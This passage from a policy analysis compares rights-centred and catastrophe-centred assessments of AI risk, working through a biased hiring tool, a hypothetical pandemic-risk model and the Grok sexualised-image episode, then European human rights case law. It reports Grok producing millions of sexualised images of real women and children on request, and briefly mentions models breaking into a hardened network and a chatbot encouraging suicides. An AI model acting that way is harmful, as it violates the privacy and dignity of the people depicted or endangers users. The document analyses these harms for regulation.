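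The AI Office intends to begin with technical discussions and use these powers where discussions are not enough. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. Signing does not settle their obligations under the Act, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could accept a company's cyber assessment and still find that the company had wrongly ignored a risk to rights. If the company disagreed, the Court of Justice would ultimately decide what "specific" means.

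When enforcement began, the European Commission's notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed five risks of large-scale harm that providers must address: the Code's four specified risks and "threats to fundamental rights". This list is closer to the negotiators' position than to the third draft. It may mean the AI Office expects companies to assess rights seriously, but a news notice cannot change the Code, and the list may only echo the wording of Article 3(65).

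The Commission has also opened channels for reporting problems. Members of the public can complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot made by the company that trained its model. Firms that build products on someone else's model can report the model's provider, and people who work with a provider can report it securely. The maker of a hiring tool could alert the AI Office to a biased model, but it might be reluctant to report a supplier it depends on.

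Much depends on companies' safety frameworks, which explain how they manage systemic risks. CSET says the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, so many companies will need examples to copy. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example framework, based mainly on that chapter, for an imaginary developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks". A company that followed it closely could plan carefully for cyberattacks and loss of control but give little thought to discrimination, though the template is not evidence of what any company has done.

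Outsiders will find it difficult to check how a company has handled risks to fundamental rights. Companies send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but they have to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove sensitive commercial information. A company that decided discrimination was not a systemic risk could leave its reasons out of the published summary, and a job applicant would have no way of knowing whether anyone had tested the model for bias.

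## Three AI systems assessed under both framings

Official schemes seldom assess the same AI system, so their texts alone do not show how much their results would differ. This section compares them on three cases: a biased hiring tool, a frontier model with a small chance of contributing to a disaster, and the mass production of sexualised images with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. The first two cases use numbers invented for illustration, while the third is a real case.

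The rights-centred assessment below uses the four HUDERIA factors (scale, scope, reversibility and probability) and also considers remedy. The catastrophe-centred assessment considers what the system can do and whether its worst plausible outcome meets a threshold, here California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

### A hiring tool that screens 200,000 people

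Suppose a tool screens 80,000 women and 120,000 men for interviews. It passes 14% of the women and 20% of the men.

$$\frac{0.14}{0.20} = 0.7 \qquad\qquad 80{,}000 \times (0.20 - 0.14) = 4{,}800$$

Women therefore pass at 0.7 times the men's rate, and the tool rejects 4,800 more women than it would if the rates were equal. Chance cannot explain this gap, which is about 35 standard errors in groups this large. Differences in qualifications might explain it, so an assessor would also have to compare men and women with similar records.

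The figure of 4,800 assumes that the employer could have interviewed more people. If it had room for only the 35,200 who passed, an equal pass rate would be 17.6%, and 2,880 women lost a place to a man. Both figures are correct, but a company that wanted to look better would publish the second because it is lower.

Under HUDERIA, the scale of the harm is serious because a job affects someone's income for years, though the harm is far less serious than death or torture. The scope is large. A new decision could reverse much of the harm if the jobs are still open. The probability is close to 100% because the tool is already causing the harm. The Council of Europe suggests that a method for combining these factors should consider both mild effects on many people and grave effects on a few, so an assessor has good grounds to grade this tool as a significant risk.

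Choosing a remedy is hard. The tool rejected 68,800 women, and it would have rejected 64,000 of them even at the men's rate. The totals don't show which women make up the other 4,800, and each rejected woman has, on average, about a 7% chance of being one of them. A court that demanded individual proof might leave nearly all the rejected women with nothing, but paying each of them for a lost job would be far too much. Reviewing all 68,800 applications would be fairer, but slow.

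Under the catastrophe-centred framing, ranking CVs is not a dangerous capability, and the tool's worst plausible outcome involves no deaths. Even if the tool screened two million people and wrongly rejected 48,000 women, it would be no closer to a threshold of 50 deaths.

### A one in 10,000 chance of a million deaths

Now suppose that a frontier model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is

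$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 100 \text{ a year}$$

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continually monitoring AI risk, defines risk this way, as the expected magnitude of harm. The 1 in 10,000 figure is hard to estimate and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that researchers have geophysical models for hazards such as climate change, but no similar models for estimating how likely an AI-assisted biological weapon is or how its losses would be distributed.

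| Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year | Chance of ten years without a disaster |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.99% |

A regulator who acted at 50 expected deaths a year would regulate the model under the middle estimate but not under the lowest. Ten years without a disaster would do little to show which estimate is right, because that outcome is almost equally likely under all three. The regulator would need about 30,000 years of disaster-free operation, added up across similar models, to rule out an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 or more with 95% confidence.

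Averaging the estimates does not solve the problem either, because the result depends mainly on the weight given to the most pessimistic estimate, which has the least evidence behind it. A regulator who thinks all three estimates equally likely should expect 370 deaths a year, and 90% of that total comes from the most pessimistic one.

Real disagreements are much wider than a factor of ten. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. That is roughly 4.7% a year, about 470 times the probability assumed here. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the experts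 were judging all AI systems together and could count a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. The survey figures also summarise expert opinion, not observed frequencies.

Older industries do have limits on probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the UK nuclear industry a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, while one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The imagined model's risk is exactly at the upper limit, so a tenfold error would put it either well above that limit or between the two limits. The nuclear limits are not based on expected deaths alone. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that nuclear regulators also require several independent layers of protection and an explicit analysis of uncertainty. It argues that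 the average is the wrong measure when a few extreme outcomes account for most of the possible loss.

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. For example, an assessor tests whether the model gives expert-level help with a pathogen. If it does, the developer applies stricter safeguards, whether the yearly probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. This makes the classification much less sensitive to a tenfold error in that probability, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It recommends that OpenAI also state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability.

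The rights-centred assessment handles this case well in principle, because the UN's severity test ranks a pandemic first whatever its probability. An assessor would struggle with the next step in HUDERIA, going through the factors for each affected group, because before a pandemic the affected group is everyone. The assessor could identify who would suffer most, such as older people and those without health care, but consulting a representative sample of the world's population about one model would be impractical.

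Each person's claim is also tiny when measured before the disaster, because the yearly risk, spread evenly over about 8 billion people, is 1 in 80 million per person. A woman who applies through the hiring tool loses six percentage points from her chance of an interview. Someone who compared the strongest individual complaint in each case could therefore rank the hiring tool first, even though a million people would die if the disaster happened. The comparison depends heavily on whether claims are measured before or after the event, and HUDERIA does not settle which to use.

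HUDERIA's last two options, restoring or compensating the victims, would be nearly worthless as remedies after a pandemic. Compensating a million victims at even $1 million each would cost $1 trillion, which few companies could pay.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok has a public account on X, the social network xAI owned at the time, and users can ask it there to answer questions or alter photographs. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in the New York Times. Many users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses.

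The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to identify sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign and research group, took a random sample of 20,000 and scaled up the result. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou's *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) give counts based on different definitions, and the second covers a later period.

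| Who counted | When Grok made the images | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear or underwear | 65%, or about 3 million, of which more than 23,000 showed children |
| AI Forensics | Before 5 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of more than 20,000 images |
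| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok carried out | 2.94% to 3.05% of 50,041 conversations |

Sampling error explains little of the spread. For CCDH's total, it is only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images in the sample, each representing about 230 on X. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging age.

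Definitions matter far more, because CCDH's total could include a beach picture that a woman requested of herself. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that CCDH noted it had not assessed consent. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), nevertheless describes all 3 million as non-consensual, which the CCDH estimate does not support. Fontana and colleagues tried to get closer to consent by checking how users described the person in the picture. Users presented themselves as that person in only 57 of 1,526 confirmed cases, though wording alone cannot prove consent or its absence.

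The much lower rate in February and March reflects both this stricter definition and new restrictions on Grok, and nobody can separate the two effects from these data. Still, 3% of 4.4 million images would be about 130,000, so the harm would have been very large under any of the definitions.

An assessor using HUDERIA could easily classify it. The images violated people's privacy and dignity, and the violations were extremely grave for children. About 81% of the people targeted in the later sample appeared to be women. The number of victims is unknown, because one person may appear in many images. The harm is difficult to reverse once copies spread, and complaining may not help much. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit of X in which reports of non-consensual sexual images led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints got images removed quickly.

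The same episode does not meet California's definition of catastrophic risk. Grok did not help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape anyone's control, and no single incident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. Grok was doing ordinary image editing, and "nudifying" tools already existed, so a developer who measured only what Grok added to existing capabilities would have found very little.

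xAI had changed how these images were distributed. Making and sharing one used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the fake in private and posting it somewhere. Fontana and colleagues describe how Grok combined these steps, since the photograph was often already on X and Grok published its answer in the same thread. Testing the model on its own would not have measured this change. But a tester who asked Grok to undress someone in a photograph could have discovered within minutes, before release, that the safeguard was missing. The testing methods of the catastrophic safety framing would have worked well here if anyone had listed this harm as something to test for.

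### How regulators responded to Grok

X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 January. The following week, it said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to create images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still allowed users to make sexual content in private. By then, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun inquiries.

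In Britain, Ofcom opened a case on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to block a site, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). On 3 February it decided that xAI, which built the model, was outside its jurisdiction in the case, as Digital Policy Alert records, though it could still investigate X, the platform that spread the images. The Information Commissioner's Office opened a separate investigation, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes.

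Ofcom narrowed its case in October to illegal content and the handling of complaints about it, after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom had not yet reached a provisional decision. Reuters had found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

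The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks to rights, and those assessments should have revealed the problem earlier. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission began a formal investigation in early 2026 and had not concluded it by 3 December, the day after the AI Act's new bans on such tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new bans are the best answer when regulators have not vigorously enforced the existing rules. Her doubt is reasonable, but the Digital Services Act applies to platforms, and the next tool of this kind may not be part of one.

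California's definition would have excluded the Grok harm even if xAI had complied fully with the law, so covering it would require a different law. The EU's rules did cover the harm, but X left it out of its assessment. Fixing that requires a regulator who checks the assessments.

### What counts as one harm, and which harms add up

The three cases come out so differently because the two kinds of assessment count different things.

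| | Rights-centred assessment | Catastrophe-centred assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of harm | One person's claim | Deaths, injuries or property damage in one incident |
| Adding across people | More victims make a case more urgent, but other people's gains do not cancel a claim | Necessary to reach the threshold |
| Unlikely disasters | Severity can come first, if the assessor thinks of the disaster | A tested capability stands in for the unknown probability |
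| Timing | Before use, then repeatedly during it | Mainly before release |
| Who can complain | The person affected | Usually nobody in advance, though staff and testers can raise the alarm |

Rights-centred assessments can add up harms, as catastrophic safety assessments do. HUDERIA, for example, counts victims when it measures scope. But a rights-centred assessor should not subtract one group's benefits from another's harms. The pleasure Grok's users took in the images does not offset the distress of the people in them.

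California's law adds up victims only within a single incident. A model that helped one attacker injure 51 people in an afternoon would meet the law's threshold, but a chatbot that encouraged 60 users to kill themselves, one at a time over a year, would not, because no incident would involve more than one death. The single-incident rule makes sense for officials who prepare for emergencies, since sudden mass casualties overwhelm hospitals and slow ones usually do not, but it is a badly incomplete measure of how much harm a model does.

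Timing also affects how much evidence an assessor has. The hiring tool's bias becomes obvious after a few thousand decisions, and an employer can then correct it. Everyone could see the Grok images within days, but by then copies were already circulating. For the pandemic, any evidence that would convince a sceptic would come too late, so an assessor has to rely on laboratory tests and on arguments about what malicious people might do.

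These differences also affect who brings a case to the authorities' attention. Women whose photographs Grok had altered could see the results and object publicly. A rejected job applicant can also complain, but she needs other applicants' results to show a pattern. A person with a 1 in 80 million risk of dying in a pandemic has no particular reason to think the case concerns them, and a complaint from them would probably fail.

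### Putting all three cases in one matrix

Risk managers often draw a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. HUDERIA permits such a grid. Saeri and colleagues used a single severity scale from 1 to 5 for 24 kinds of AI risk, including discrimination, loss of privacy and weapons. The top level meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm such as a global collapse of democracy. So one scale can cover both human rights harms and catastrophic ones, but a given grade may not mean the same thing for both.

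Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms their scale treats as equivalent may not be. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The monetary anchors have the same problem. If a million deaths equals $100 billion, each death is worth $100,000. California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, would imply $20 million per victim, 200 times as much. Neither scale was meant to price a life, but anyone who uses one to rank a financial risk above a deadly one is accepting such a price.

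Grok would be even harder to place. The episode has no death toll and no obvious cost in dollars, so the assessor would have to make a qualitative judgment about how millions of sexualised images compare with, say, 99 casualties, the upper limit of the middle grade. Two careful people could easily disagree by a whole level. Gasiola and colleagues cite scholars who regard any measurement of a fundamental right's value as inherently contradictory, though they think numbers and rights can be compatible if severity comes first.

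Wide probability bands can hide large differences in risk. If the lowest band is "less than 1% a year", a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster falls in the same square as one with a 1 in 100,000 chance. The tenfold error no longer matters, but the regulator cannot distinguish two models whose expected death tolls differ by a factor of 100. Narrower bands would separate them, but the result would again depend on an unreliable estimate.

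A grid also leaves out whether an interference with a right was lawful, who suffered it, and what remedy they have, all of which matter in a rights case. Police scanning a crowd for a kidnapped child could get the same score as police scanning it for fare dodgers. Two hiring tools that reject the same number of women could also score the same, even if only one company lets the women appeal.

A better arrangement would be one shared register of risks with two separate tests for action. A regulator would intervene if a system seriously threatened people's rights or had a capability that could plausibly cause mass casualties, and either would be enough. All three cases would then qualify, without anyone having to weigh lost job interviews against deaths. The employer and the model developer could still share the work of testing and reporting, as US agencies could under the 2024 White House memo.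 The regulator would need to compare the cases only if it had too few staff to handle all three. It would then have to set an order and defend it, probably in part for reasons not included in any grid, such as the fact that people were already asking X to take the Grok images down.

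## What human rights law requires and forbids in preventing catastrophe

A government does not necessarily have a legal duty to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic just because its regulator has good reasons to rank that risk first. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, now treats catastrophic risk from AI as a human rights matter. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports. His earlier warnings had mostly been about harms such as loss of privacy. He now demanded "cast iron guarantees" of safety and red lines agreed by the countries that host AI, according to Free Press Journal's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns*. He also wanted independent checks, as Katanich (2026) notes in *UN rights chief warns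 how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*.

A speech by Türk does not create legal duties, and no international court appears to have ruled on catastrophic risk from AI. Lawyers who think governments are legally required to act rely on older cases about a stalker, a rubbish tip, a mudslide and heatwaves.

### A threat to one family

Ahmet Osman was a London schoolboy whose teacher became obsessed with him. The school told the police about the teacher, and someone repeatedly vandalised the family's home. In March 1988 the teacher shot and wounded Ahmet and killed his father. The family argued that the police should have prevented the attack.

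In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights set the main test under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which protects the right to life. Authorities that know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person from someone else's crimes must take reasonable steps that might be expected to avoid that risk.

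The family lost because a psychiatrist had found the teacher fit to work, nobody had evidence linking him to the vandalism, and his threats were not clearly about the Osmans. The judges also refused to place an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the police. English courts have read the test strictly. Lord Phillips, a senior judge, took it to require a very high degree of risk, in a passage quoted in Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022).

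The test could apply if a man told a chatbot that he was about to kill his neighbour and the company reported this to the police. It would not cover a frontier model with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of contributing to a pandemic, because the danger is not immediate and the authorities could not identify the people at risk.

### A rubbish tip and a mudslide

Maşallah Öneryıldız lived in an Istanbul slum beside a municipal rubbish tip. In May 1991 experts warned that the tip had no means of preventing an explosion of methane from its rotting waste. The methane exploded in April 1993, and the landslide of refuse killed 39 people, including nine members of his family, according to Quimbee's case brief *Öneryildiz v. Turkey*.

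In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found in *Öneryildiz v. Turkey* that the authorities had violated the right to life, because they had known of the danger and had not installed a gas-extraction system, which would not have cost too much. *Asserting the right to life* describes the case as the first successful claim under Article 2 about industry. The judges held that the duty to protect life covers any activity that may endanger it, "whether public or not". For dangerous activities, a state must have rules suited to the particular risk that cover licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision.

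That list would make a reasonable outline for a law on frontier AI. A state could license the largest developers, require them to protect model weights from theft and send inspectors. Deciding which AI counts as a dangerous activity is difficult, since most people use even the most capable models for harmless work. A judge could hardly treat all software development like a methane-filled rubbish tip, but might treat a model that way if it gives amateurs expert-level help with a pathogen. The judge would need the capability tests used in catastrophe-centred schemes to identify such models.

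The European Court of Human Rights found another violation in 2008, in *Budayeva and Others v. Russia*, over a mudslide that hit the Russian mountain town of Tyrnauz in July 2000. The mudslide killed eight people, according to UNEP, the UN's environment agency. Over the previous year, officials responsible for the town had received four warnings about a damaged dam and the lack of observation posts, the last of them eleven days before the mudslide. They allocated no money for repairs until after the disaster. The Court said that states deserve more leeway with natural hazards than with dangerous human activities. On that reasoning, a government would get less leeway with a dangerous AI model than with a mudslide. In 2012, the Court applied the same duty to a reservoir close to people's homes, in *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia*.

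People who complain before a disaster have been less successful. In 1997, after the Swiss government renewed a nuclear power station's licence, the Court rejected a complaint from nearby residents because they had not shown that they faced a specific, grave and imminent danger. Their case concerned access to a court rather than the right to life, but anyone who challenged the release of a frontier model would face a similar objection.

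### The older women and the climate

The Court became more willing to consider long-term, collective risk in 2024. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members, all over 80, complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change and that heatwaves were harming their health. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), the Court found by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8, which protects private and family life. The country had missed its past emissions targets and had not quantified how much it could still emit. According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release on the judgment (2024), the judges did not examine the right to life separately but noted that its principles are largely similar to those under Article 8.

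Two parts of the reasoning would help someone bringing a case about AI. First, a state cannot excuse itself by pointing to other states' failures. Second, it was enough that reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm; the applicants did not have to prove that those measures would have prevented the harm. After an AI-assisted attack, victims might therefore only have to show that a compulsory test before release would have had a real chance of revealing the danger.

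But the judges refused to apply their older environmental cases directly to climate change. Those cases involved a particular source of pollution and people who lived near it, whereas greenhouse gases come from almost every activity. A future court could likewise refuse to apply the climate rules to AI. Like the pollution in the older cases, frontier AI comes from a few identifiable sources, mostly large companies, but like climate change it could harm people anywhere.

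### General Comment 36 and the case for a duty

The broadest official reading of the right to life is General Comment 36 (2019), by the Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under the comment, states must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life and can breach this duty even if nobody dies. They must also take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to groups outside government. The comment is influential but not binding. Its passage on weapons fits an AI model that could help terrorists make a pathogen, so the duty to prevent this kind of misuse has a firmer basis than any duty to prevent loss of control.

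Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that states must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has four main steps:

1. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats of every kind, including natural disasters, so an AI system that nobody controls would count too.
2. This duty covers private companies' activities as well as the state's own.
3. A grave threat need not be certain or imminent, because states must take precautions.
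4. Some experts think AI could cause extinction, and nobody has shown that the risk is zero.

The third step is the weakest. The Committee endorsed precaution for environmental damage and climate change, as did the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in a 2017 opinion on the environment. To extend precaution to AI, Druzin and colleagues rely on the principle that rights must be effective in practice. They quote Yuval Shany, who led the drafting of General Comment 36 and compared ignoring the causes of a violation to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. Their argument gives courts a good reason to extend precaution to AI, but it does not show that any court has done so.

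They also cite *Billy v Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered a threat from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The reasoning helps them more than the outcome, because the Committee found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders who had complained. A government could make the same defence about AI for as long as it could plausibly claim that it still had time.

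Critics object to precaution itself. McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, calls the case against regulating AI for existential risk "overwhelming", on the grounds that AI's benefits are certain and there is no consensus about the danger. Castro and McLaughlin argue that precaution would slow innovation because of exaggerated fears. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who accepts it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The objections are stronger when applied to extinction risk than to cyberattacks and weapons. McGinnis wrote in 2022, and Castro and McLaughlin in 2019, before a government laboratory observed models breaking into a hardened network without help.

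Another critic, Hin-Yan Liu, thinks human rights should stop being the only standard for assessing harm to people, so that other kinds of protection can develop. This is more a warning against relying on the right to life alone than an objection to using it.

### When experts disagree

A claimant would have to show that the authorities knew or ought to have known about the danger. In the climate case, the Court relied on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose findings neither Switzerland nor the governments that intervened had disputed. No comparable set of agreed findings exists for AI-caused extinction, though the UN's new scientific panel on AI may eventually produce one.

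Complete agreement may not be necessary. In Istanbul, three local councils tried to have the 1991 report on the tip set aside, but the Court still relied on it. The report described a particular site and a mechanism that other experts later confirmed. A test report on a named model could have the same legal effect, but a survey of experts' general views on extinction probably could not.

Testing therefore makes it harder for a government to deny that it knew of a risk. British ministers, for example, can hardly deny knowing about GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability after their own AI Security Institute published a report on it. The words "ought to have known" are there to stop a government from protecting itself by not testing. *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* argues that when judges decide what a state ought to have known, they also make a value judgement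 about how much they can reasonably expect of it. If a cheap test would reveal a deadly capability, a government would have little excuse for not arranging it.

### Who could complain, and against whom

OpenAI cannot violate the ECHR, because human rights treaties bind states. A claimant would have to argue that a state failed to regulate the company. For most leading developers, that state is the United States or China, and neither is a party to the ECHR. The United States has ratified the UN covenant but does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. But the EU already regulates foreign companies that sell models in its market, so European governments could not simply claim that they were powerless.

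A victim abroad would have more trouble bringing a claim. According to the Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion, a state can be responsible when activities inside its territory cause significant damage to people outside it. Druzin and colleagues think this principle clearly applies to AI. The European Court takes a narrower view. On the day of the Swiss judgment, it rejected a complaint by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries because they were outside those countries' jurisdiction. If a French company's model contributed to a pandemic, a victim in Nairobi would probably have no claim against France at the European Court, though a victim in Lyon might.

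Even people inside the right country may not count as victims. The four Swiss women who applied as individuals did not, although they were over 80 and heatwaves made them ill. The Court requires intense personal exposure to the danger and a pressing need for individual protection, and it does not accept complaints made simply in the public interest. If each person faced a risk of 1 in 80 million, nobody would be more exposed than anyone else.

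The Swiss association succeeded because the judges made an allowance for groups in climate cases, on the grounds that climate change is a common concern of humankind and burdens later generations. An AI safety group could argue that extinction is even more of a common concern. The argument about generations would be harder to use, because extinction would leave no future generation to bear a burden. The judges also confined states' legal obligations to people alive now, and treated the burden on future generations as an added reason for courts to review political decisions.

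### What a court could order

The European Court ruled ten years after the Osman shooting, eleven after the Istanbul explosion and almost eight after the Tyrnauz mudslide. The Swiss women first wrote to their government in November 2016 and won in April 2024. Developers would release several generations of AI models in that time. The Court can order urgent interim measures, but mostly does so to protect identifiable people in imminent danger, such as someone facing deportation to a country that tortures prisoners.

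The Court's judgments also leave governments a lot of choice. It declined to tell Switzerland which climate measures to adopt. In August 2024 the Swiss government said it already met the requirements and criticised the Court's reasoning, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*. The case was still open in April 2026. A successful claim about AI would probably end similarly, with the Court finding that the state needed a proper system of regulation rather than ordering it to withdraw a particular model.

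The risk of prosecution could influence officials sooner. In the Öneryıldız judgment, the Court held that a state may violate the right to life by failing to prosecute officials who fully understood a danger, had the power to prevent it and did nothing. A minister who ignored a test report could therefore face a criminal investigation after an attack that killed a few hundred people, but no investigation would be possible after one that killed everyone.

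The Court also said informing the residents would not have been enough without practical measures to protect them. A European state that copied California's disclosure rules for developers might still fail to meet this standard if it knew that a model was dangerous and had no power to act.

### A law that scans every conversation

The duty to prevent deaths has limits, because protective measures can violate rights. In Osman, the judges accepted that the police had to respect the teacher's presumption of innocence and could not arrest him or search his home without enough suspicion.

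Suppose a European country wants to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. It passes a law requiring chatbot companies to check every user's identity, scan all conversations for signs of weapons work, store the conversations for five years and report suspicious users to the police. The law interferes with the right to privacy under Article 8 of the ECHR, so a court would apply the proportionality test.

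A human rights assessment would start with legality. The law has to be public, and clear enough for people to know what companies scan their conversations for and who may read the results. A confidential deal between a ministry and a chatbot company would fail this test. The aim is easy to justify, since Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows limits on privacy for national security, public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of health. If the police later searched the stored conversations for tax fraud, they would need a separate justification.

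Suitability is harder to show, because some would-be attackers would switch to a model they can download and run at home, where no company scans anything. The law does not have to catch everyone, but it would fail this part of the test if nearly every serious attacker could easily get around it.

Suppose that 30 million people keep using the scanned chatbots and that ten of them want to make a weapon. The scanner catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. The chance that a flagged person is planning an attack is then

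$$\frac{9}{9 + 30{,}000} \approx 0.03\%$$

To find nine attackers, the police would receive about 30,000 reports on innocent people, many of them probably students, nurses and novelists. The scanner still narrows the search from 30 million people to 30,000, so the law might pass the suitability test.

To decide whether the law is necessary, the court would look for a milder measure that works about as well. The state could require companies to block detailed help with dangerous pathogens for everyone except verified researchers, and to scan only those researchers' conversations. If 20,000 people registered, the same scanner would wrongly flag about 20 of them. If the block also stopped nine of the ten attackers, the law requiring companies to scan everyone would be unnecessary. If the block stopped only five, the broader law would stop four more, and the court would have to weigh stopping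 those four against the privacy of 30 million people.

The European Court's decisions on surveillance suggest that the broad law would be hard to defend. In *Podchasov v Russia* (2024), the Court ruled against a law that made messaging services store everyone's communications and help the security services decrypt them. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but only with strong safeguards, including independent approval from the start. The chatbot law would be much easier to defend if it set short storage periods, required independent approval before the police read anything, and gave people a way to challenge a report.

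The severity of a possible attack matters, but it cannot settle the case on its own, even if, as the government would reply, a single attacker could kill a million people. Otherwise a government could justify almost any intrusion by describing a terrible enough disaster. Putting severity first is sensible when deciding which risks to investigate, but dangerous when deciding how much of people's privacy to take away, unless the state can also show that the measure works and that nothing milder would.

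### Secrets, research and model weights

Other safety measures raise different problems.

| Measure | What it limits | Hardest question |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping test results secret | The public's access to information about dangers to life | How much people need to know to protect themselves |
| Banning publication of some research | Freedom of expression | Whether vaccine researchers also need the details |
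| Banning the release of a model's weights | Property and possibly freedom of expression | Whether an equally capable model is already available |
| Shutting down a model that is in use | Property, and services that depend on the model | Whether hospitals and other users have a substitute |

Secrecy is hard to reconcile with the Istanbul and Tyrnauz judgments, which both require states to inform people about dangers to their lives. A government can probably meet this duty without publishing instructions for a weapon. The Istanbul residents needed to know that the tip could explode, and people who rely on a hospital's computers may similarly need to know that a new model can break into them, but they don't need to know how. The risk of publishing such instructions would not excuse a government that hid the danger altogether, perhaps to protect a company's share price.

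One strong argument for restricting model weights is that nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copied it. This makes it reasonable to act before release, but it also means that a ban achieves little if a similar model is already online. The European Court has not decided whether model weights count as expression.

Governments have more freedom to restrict products than to monitor people. Druzin and colleagues cite trade cases in which World Trade Organization judges allowed states to rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. EU judges allow protective measures while a health risk is still uncertain, provided the measures are objective and do not discriminate. A ban on selling a dangerous model could therefore survive its maker's challenge even if experts disagreed about the danger. Those cases were about goods such as asbestos and pesticides, so they offer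 much less support for reading millions of private conversations.

### Emergency powers

Article 15 of the ECHR lets a state suspend some of its obligations, a step called derogation, during a war or another public emergency that threatens "the life of the nation". The measures must be strictly required by the situation and consistent with the state's other international obligations. The state must also tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe what it is doing and why.

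A government may derogate from some human rights obligations before a disaster happens. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UK derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the UK had faced an emergency in 2001, even though al-Qaeda had not yet attacked Britain. It still ruled against the UK, because the law applied only to foreigners while British suspects who posed the same kind of threat remained free.

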